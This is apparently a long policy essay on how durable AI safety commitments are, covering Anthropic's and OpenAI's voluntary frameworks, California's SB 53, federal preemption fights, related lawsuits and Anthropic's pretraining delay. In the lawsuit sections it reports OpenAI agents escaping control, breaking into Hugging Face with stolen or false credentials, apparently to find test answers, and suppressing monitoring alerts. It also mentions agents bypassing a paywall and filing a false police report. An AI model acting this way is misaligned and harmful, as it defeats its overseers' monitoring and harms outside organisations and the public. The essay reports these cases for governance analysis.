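The original pledge was weaker than many people assumed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote and, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

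Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company made the change because a developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to others with weaker protections. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it withdrew its promise before the promise had required a pause. But a pause looks less hypothetical given that, two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level researcher threshold, which it then replaced.

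Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would break. Keeping the old policy would also have given Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have triggered expensive safeguards. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company would now rely on "reasonable-to-us arguments" when deciding whether to release a model.

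Anthropic's new policy probably gives outsiders better information about what the company is doing, but less to hold it to. Campaigners could have quoted the old pledge if Anthropic released a model without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a report that calls the industry's risk high and explains why it is going ahead anyway, as long as its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, approve the report.

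### When a rival's conduct lets OpenAI relax

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

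These are real conditions, and the public acknowledgement would at least alert campaigners. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

Anthropic's new policy makes the opposite adjustment, starting from a lower level of protection and adding more in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can greatly accelerate research, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Neither condition applies in a close race between developers with uneven safeguards.

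OpenAI's framework has still had some effect. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework as its Astra model approached the highest risk level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The timing deserves some suspicion, but on 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level under the existing framework and would need stronger safeguards. The new monitoring used about 20% more computing power, a substantial burden that OpenAI accepted only after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had made weak safeguards damaging to the company too.

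### Why promises weaken

A company can weaken a promise without breaking it if the wording is loose enough. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its specific commitments don't cover. Anthropic could briefly consider a pause, decide against it and still keep this promise.

An AI company also writes its own rules and can change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. It has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026.

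Small amendments can matter too. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released the first model to which that standard applied. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the change barely affected the overall risk. Both explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic reported the missed deadline itself. But in both cases Anthropic itself decided to loosen a rule that it had to meet.

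Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that depart from their published frameworks, but this does not necessarily make their voluntary promises legally binding. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that the law does not require.

Promises are also easier to abandon when the people who cared about them leave. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the OpenAI team that was supposed to receive a fifth of the company's computing power, and the team dissolved within days of their departure. More recently, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

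Outsiders also lose interest, and some of the people watching a company will probably change jobs before a ten-year promise is up. One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, made two of the sites that the Future of Life Institute recommends for tracking companies' safety practices. As of July 2026, he had not updated either since September 2025.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government may also pressure a company to break a promise it wants to keep. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, signed in 2025 and worth up to $200 million, did not allow the military to use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. It threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict the company's business with military contractors, or to force it to cooperate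 under a law meant for national emergencies.

Anthropic refused and lost the contract, and the government applied the label in February. The company sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to withdraw its limits, but it didn't need to, because OpenAI was willing to sell on looser terms. The military also showed other companies how it could harm them if they refused. A developer with a large government business now has to consider that risk before conceding to campaigners.

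Anthropic's limits were also narrower than some supporters may have assumed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei was asked about his company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. A company can't check whether a customer is respecting its limits without seeing how the customer uses its model.

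Governments can also push companies toward more restraint. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. Four months earlier, the same administration had punished the company for too much restraint. Whether a company keeps a promise can depend on which kind of restraint the government wants at the time.

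### Facial recognition, by promise and by law

Campaigners pressed both companies and legislatures over police use of facial recognition in the same years, which allows a rare comparison. Researchers had found that commercial systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and civil liberties groups had pressed Amazon for two years to stop selling its system to police. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, three companies acted within four days of each other. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until Congress passed a law.

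San Francisco had already banned its own departments, including the police, from using the technology in 2019, and other cities and states followed. The table compares the three companies with six of the laws five years after their promises.

| Restraint | Route | Began | Position in mid-2025 | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | June 2020 | Still in place | 5 years |
| Amazon | Company | June 2020 | Extended indefinitely in 2021 | 5 years |
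| Microsoft | Company | June 2020 | Still in place | 5 years |
| San Francisco | City ban | 2019 | Still in place | 6 years |
| Boston | City ban | June 2020 | Still in place | 5 years |
| Portland, Oregon | City ban | September 2020 | Still in place | Nearly 5 years |
| New Orleans | City ban | December 2020 | Relaxed in July 2022 | 19 months |
| Virginia | State ban on local police use without legislators' approval | July 2021 | Replaced in July 2022 | 12 months |
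| California | State ban on use with police body cameras | January 2020 | Expired in January 2023 | 3 years |

All three company promises survived, compared with three of the six laws. The table exaggerates how often laws failed, because it includes the best-known reversals and leaves out many city bans that lasted. Even so, it suggests that laws don't always last longer than promises.

This is probably because the companies gave up very little. Microsoft said it had no US police customers for the technology, and Amazon had only a few known ones. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI dominated the market, and large companies had little reason to risk their reputations to join them. The cities and states gave up something their police wanted. In New Orleans and Virginia, officials argued that the technology would help fight violent crime, and politicians who had voted for a ban in 2020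 or 2021 had to defend it to voters worried about murder rates.

The promises and the laws also had gaps. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's software, despite Amazon's ban on police use. IBM won a contract in 2023 to build a biometric system for the British government. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police officers had asked other agencies several times to run searches for them. Counting the restraints still in place therefore overstates how much they changed.

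Virginia and New Orleans kept specific restrictions after their reversals. Virginia replaced its ban with a law that requires software to reach 98% accuracy in federal tests, and New Orleans limited searches mainly to violent crimes. Opponents could argue against both changes before each vote. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons, it kept only general language about human oversight and international law, and the public learned of the change afterward.

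### Promises that outlast the campaign

Companies have kept some of their promises. OpenAI released its former employees from the ban on criticising it, and that release has lasted. Anthropic has kept the safeguards that were already running when it revised its policy, and most food companies met the cage-free pledges that fell due by 2024. Anthropic also finished one of its new roadmap goals early. The goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026.

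That goal was specific and had a deadline, which made failure easy to spot. It also didn't require the company to slow down. Being specific isn't enough on its own, since OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power was specific too. But keeping that promise meant giving up computing power OpenAI wanted for its products, and nobody outside could check how much it was providing.

The cost of keeping a promise can also change after a company makes it. Police facial recognition remained a small and unpopular business for Amazon and Microsoft, while military AI became a large market that Google's competitors were entering. A promise to pause gets more expensive as models improve, because the company would have to hold back more valuable models. This makes it one of the promises companies are most likely to drop before they have to act on it.

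Concessions last longest when a company carries them out at once and can't easily reverse them. OpenAI wrote to former employees to release them from their agreements, so it would now need each person's consent to reinstate those agreements. General Electric sold its nuclear weapons business and would have had to buy or build another one to return. A promise about future conduct is less durable because the company must decide again to keep it whenever that becomes inconvenient.

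A company may also take a step that it refused to promise in advance. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic behaved better than its written policy required, but it can also end the pause whenever it likes without breaking a promise.

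## How secure is a law once it has passed?

A company can't drop a law on its own the way it can drop a promise. But a law can still stop working if officials don't enforce it, or if politicians or judges delay it, narrow it or strike it down. SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier developers, has faced both threats since it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### A disputed clause in February

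SB 53 had been in effect for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog that Johnston founded, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards the framework requires at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so releasing the model without those safeguards could break the law.

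OpenAI denied the breach. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the dispute was about when the safeguards apply. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it needed them only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability in tests. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

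The Midas Project also questioned OpenAI's evidence on long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test for it, so the company relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The watchdog pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI may well have always intended the rule to mean what it now says it means. But it explained the rule in the report released with the model, when it could easily have amended the framework first. Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

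A cautious attorney general might still avoid this as a first case, because a judge who accepted OpenAI's reading would show other developers that vague wording protects them. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Missing risk tiers in September

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In it, OpenAI says it will assign each new model a tier from one to three for each risk, and that the tier determines the safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*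 (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the safety reports for these three releases mentions a tier. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53, California's AI safety law.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, which partly answers the complaint about cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't include an assessment for loss of control. This was a strange risk to leave out, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier.

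The September complaint looks stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether a report contains a tier. OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them. That defence would help only partly, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks.

The possible fine is small in either case. At $1 million per violation, three releases would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Harmful manipulation probably falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves three risks. If a court counted each missing tier for those three risks separately, the nine violations would cost at most $9 million. At its revenue rate in early 2026, OpenAI earned that much in a little over three hours.

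Neither complaint appears to have led to a fine. But European officials, as well as California's attorney general, could ask OpenAI about the tiers missing from its framework. The framework uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its four risks match the ones in the EU's code of practice, so OpenAI seems to have written one document for both California and the EU.

### Why California sued under older laws

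Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models, tested them in an environment it knew to be flawed, and for weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging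 Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that the company reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53, which California had passed specifically for companies like OpenAI.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to a forum post in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing very capable models without safeguards to match the risk. He also argues that it acted fraudulently because it misled the public about safety and its agents used impersonation and stolen or false credentials to enter other organisations' systems. A public nuisance, such as pollution or a blocked road, interferes with rights that a community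 shares. Bonta applies the idea to AI agents that could attack anything connected to the internet.

The older laws give him some powers that SB 53 doesn't:

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct it covers | Missing or misleading disclosures, unreported incidents, departures from a framework | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Interference with rights a community shares |
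| Money the state can seek | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus restitution | Mainly the cost of ending the nuisance |
| Order to change conduct | Not in its penalty clause | Yes | Yes |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general, other public prosecutors, some private plaintiffs | Public lawyers, people with a special injury |

The order to change conduct probably matters most in this case. SB 53 sets no general standard of care for testing a model, but Bonta is asking a judge to find that OpenAI's testing was unacceptable and order the company to change it. This is close to what SB 1047 would have required, though a judge's order would bind only OpenAI and would come after an attack.

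The penalties are harder to predict. The complaint names two defendants, the company and the foundation that controls it. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half of a single maximum fine under SB 53. But courts can count many more violations when a company misleads the public. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The lower court had counted the company's misleading communications separately under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on advertising.

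SB 53 may still come up in the case. A breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were in its published framework, SB 53 also prohibits failing to follow them. Proving the link to catastrophic risk could be difficult, though, because the known harm at Hugging Face was far below the scale in SB 53's definition.

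OpenAI seems to accept that SB 53 has a gap here. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that on 22 August, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to monitoring during training and evaluation and to strengthen its cybersecurity rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 a year earlier. Because the law already existed, the company could propose amending it, although the legislature would have to agree.

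### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, which leaves about two-thirds undisclosed.

The 80 incidents may differ greatly in seriousness. An agent that briefly reaches a website it shouldn't is a smaller problem than hundreds of agents breaking into another company. But outsiders can't judge how serious the incidents were, and Bonta says he can't either. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office.

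SB 53's reporting duty might not have revealed the other incidents even if OpenAI had fully complied. Many may have fallen outside the law's narrow definition of a critical incident, and the state publishes only anonymised totals of the reports it receives. The number became public because an official with the power to demand documents investigated a particular company. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later.

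California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the practices and the alleged nuisance, and to pay civil penalties, restitution and any profits it made from the violations. A final order may take a long time. Ten Californian cities and counties used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint in a case that began in 2000, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. The court can order temporary changes sooner, but OpenAI will probably have released many more models before the case ends.

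Pusateri also told Boone that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. That is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but a weak defence of OpenAI's conduct. Four advocacy groups had already sued five companies on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and cites an agent that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

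Campaigners can't sue a developer under SB 53, so this second suit could show whether they can use the Unfair Competition Law instead. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may qualify if it spent its own resources countering the practice. If the four groups convince a judge that they have standing, they may be able to win a court order without waiting for Bonta, though they can't collect civil penalties.

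Attorneys general elsewhere have also acted without a frontier AI law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general had sued in June, alleging that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

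General laws cover conduct that legislators didn't foresee, and a company can't get rid of one by lobbying against an AI bill. But they are vague. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't specify how many tests a developer must run, while SB 53 specifies which topics developers must cover and when they must publish. New laws can also help enforce older ones, because a published framework gives an attorney general specific statements to compare with what the company did, even in a lawsuit under the older law.

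### When a company asks a court to strike down a law

Companies can also ask a court to strike down a law. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they trained on. On 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

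xAI argues that AB 2013 violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. It says that its knowledge of its datasets is property and that being forced to publish it destroys its value. It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The Institute for Law & AI points out that AB 2013 doesn't define how detailed its "high-level summary" must be. That could make the property claim hard to assess, because a short enough summary might reveal nothing valuable. The law also has no enforcement clause, so the institute expects that Bonta would have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

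A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend AB 2013, and xAI appealed. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has joined a brief defending a California AI transparency law on appeal.

SB 53 is better protected against the property argument because developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish. The speech argument is a greater threat. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and misinformation. Safety tests are more factual and less political than those reports, so a court may treat them differently. But SB 53 depends almost entirely on making companies publish information, so a single broad ruling against compelled disclosure would remove most of it.

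### Congress and the moratorium that failed

Federal preemption would be a faster way to override state laws. The US Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law, so Congress can override SB 53 and the RAISE Act without either state's consent.

On 22 May 2025, before California had passed SB 53, House Republicans passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The bill used a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. To make the moratorium eligible for this procedure, Senate Republicans tied it to federal broadband money.

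The moratorium lost support because many Republicans also wanted states to regulate AI. Republican governors and attorneys general objected, as did advocates for children and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

That vote makes state laws look more secure than they were. Some senators who supported preemption voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear the moratorium would fail. Supporters tried again late in the year through the annual defence bill, and failed. Both attempts used bills that Congress felt it had to pass, so opponents had to watch legislation that had little to do with AI.

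### What an executive order can do

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It didn't repeal or suspend any of them, because an executive order instructs federal departments and can't cancel a state statute. Developers still had to comply with SB 53 three weeks later, as planned.

The order instead told federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways:

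- The Justice Department had to create a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify laws that it considered onerous.
- States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies had to consider similar conditions for other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when existing federal law does so.
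- White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

Each of these has legal limits. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. It could argue that California is regulating business across the whole country, but the Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in 2023, when pork producers challenged California's ban on selling meat from tightly confined pigs. A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it the authority, and Congress has passed no general law on AI safety that could provide it.

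The threat to funding may be more effective, even if courts later limit it. The federal government had allocated California about $1.9 billion from the broadband programme, though the order concerned only money not needed for building networks. A governor who thinks the threat is unlawful may still worry about the budget. Legislators in a smaller state may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble, and nobody can count how many bills are dropped before they are introduced.

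A later president can revoke the order with a signature. In that respect it resembles a company policy more than a law.

### Colorado rewrites its law before it starts

Trump's order criticised Colorado's AI Act by name. Governor Jared Polis said he had reservations about the Act when he signed it in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, and was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

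Polis and the technology industry wanted changes almost immediately, but legislators failed to agree on any in the spring of 2025. Polis called a special session that August, mainly about the state budget, and legislators used it to move the law's start date to 30 June 2026. The session opened on 21 August, and Polis signed the delay on 28 August.

In April 2026 xAI sued to block the Act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May, weeks before the Act's new start date, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them and letting them challenge the result. The Act's broader duty to prevent discrimination never took effect.

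The federal pressure probably encouraged the final change, but it can't explain the earlier ones. Colorado's governor had doubts from the start, and the first delay came more than three months before Trump's order. The long wait before the law took effect also gave opponents three legislative sessions to weaken it before anyone had used it. Opponents of SB 53 had only three months, while opponents of the RAISE Act have had more than a year.

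### Europe postpones some duties

The EU's postponement took longer and did less damage. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Parliament and national governments then had to agree on a text. The change became law in July 2026, about eight months after the proposal and shortly before the main rules were due to apply.

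Companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. Those that build AI into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, a delay of a year. The deadlines for general-purpose models did not change.

The amendment gave frontier developers less relief than the headlines suggested. But it showed that the EU can reopen the Act after passing it, and the next amendment could change the duties that survived this one. A duty that companies already follow is probably safer than one that has not taken effect, because postponing it would no longer save them the cost of preparing.

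### A federal law with a ceiling or a floor

The next attempt at preemption in Congress had support from both parties. In June 2026, two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, drafted a federal AI law that would preempt state laws for three years. Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July.

A three-year preemption would be much shorter than the ten-year one the House approved in 2025, but it could still outlast several generations of AI models. The state laws it covered would normally stay on the books, and states could enforce them again if the federal law expired. However, Congress could renew the preemption, or a state could repeal a law it can't enforce.

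If Congress passes its own law, how much campaigners lose depends on what that law requires and whether states may go further. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules, as the federal minimum wage does. A ceiling with strong duties might be better for safety than SB 53, because it would cover developers in every state. One with weak duties would be worse, because campaigners could no longer seek stricter rules from any state.

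Trahan revised the proposal in November to preserve stronger state laws, making it more of a floor. If Congress passed that version, California could keep any rules that go further than the federal ones. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which is the problem most of them want preemption to solve. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress when Bonta sued, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

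### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which makes Congress much less likely to pass a federal law that imposes weak duties and bars states from imposing stronger ones. From 3 January 2027, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, and Republicans won't be able to pass preemption through a budget bill without Democratic votes, as they tried to do in 2025. Until then, the outgoing Congress can still attach preemption to a must-pass bill.

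The result doesn't give campaigners a strong federal law. Trump can veto one until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. His executive order remains in force, and the Justice Department can keep suing states.

Not all Democrats oppose preemption, as Trahan's part in the June draft shows. A deal that trades weaker state laws for federal safety rules is still possible, and those rules could now be stronger because Democrats have more power to refuse a bad deal. One reason to expect further attempts at preemption is that industry-backed political funds such as Leading the Future were spending on these elections partly to get a single national standard.

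States can also change their own laws without Congress. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and a new governor could sign amendments that strengthen or weaken SB 53. California's legislature would need only a simple majority in each chamber to weaken it, as it did to pass it.

### Undoing a law compared with undoing a promise

The table compares some reversals and attempted reversals by companies and governments:

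| Change | Who had to agree | Notice to the public | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025 | Google's management | None | No minimum |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 2026 | Chief executive, responsible officer and board | Due by the day the change takes effect | No minimum |
| Colorado's first delay, 2025 | Both chambers and the governor | Public session | 8 days |
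| EU delay, 2025–26 | Parliament and national governments, on a Commission proposal | Published proposal | About 8 months |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | House, Senate and president | Public votes | Failed 40 days after the House vote |
| Leaving SB 53 unenforced | Attorney general | None | No minimum |

Colorado's legislature changed the Act in eight days, which shows that a legislature can move almost as fast as a company once its leaders agree. But legislators had argued about the Act for more than a year, so both sides knew it might change. Anthropic's staff may also have argued before the company dropped its pledge, but outsiders couldn't take part.

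Public notice is useful only to groups that can act on it. Opponents of the federal moratorium had time to organise governors, attorneys general and senators between May and July 2025. A group that closes its legislative campaign when the governor signs the bill will miss the chance to organise such opposition. Defending a law therefore costs money for as long as the law matters, much as animal groups have to keep checking that companies honour their cage-free pledges.

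The easiest way to undo a law is not to enforce it, because one official can do that by taking no action, and campaigners have no vote or announcement to oppose. The Midas Project's complaints partly remedy this by putting specific allegations on the public record, which makes them more awkward to ignore. From 1 January 2027, such a group can also take a complaint to New York, where the RAISE Act copies most of SB 53's text. If a developer publishes the same framework in both states and then departs from it, either state's attorney general will be able to fine the developer.

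## Does a win reach the competitors?

A concession from one developer binds only that developer. If its rivals don't slow down, the industry's pace hardly changes and the cautious company falls behind. The clearest test came in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

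*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay "very substantial." He reasoned that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, six weeks would use up almost half of it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

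Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost of a delay, especially as Amodei published a plan for legislation in the same essay.

### Six weeks for Anthropic, two or three days for everyone

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is about 6% of the 42 days Anthropic gave up. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

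The estimate is so low mainly because it assumes that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments and use existing models to write code. They can apply what they learn to the large run when it starts in January, so the company probably recovers much of the lost time.

A delay would therefore achieve more if it also stopped this research, if rivals matched it, or if Anthropic repeated it for every model. The group's results for a different policy show how much repetition matters. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested similar waits with the same group's latest model.

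| Restraint | Milestone delayed | Modelled delay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
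| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable because their milestones differ, and Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are highly uncertain. Those estimates also rest on the generous assumption that a 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. But a two-week wait for each improvement has a much larger effect in the forecasting model than a single six-week delay, because it slows the process by which each AI system helps to build the next. Even with such a wait, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

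Amodei argued in September that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would gain less time than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized the 14-day promise more harshly. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

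The best reply is that the delay was always meant to work alongside other measures. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of rules he wants Congress to impose on everyone, and Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice. A company that has tried a waiting period can tell legislators what it lost by waiting and which loopholes its staff found. But if no law or matching promise follows, the delay gains only the two or three days.

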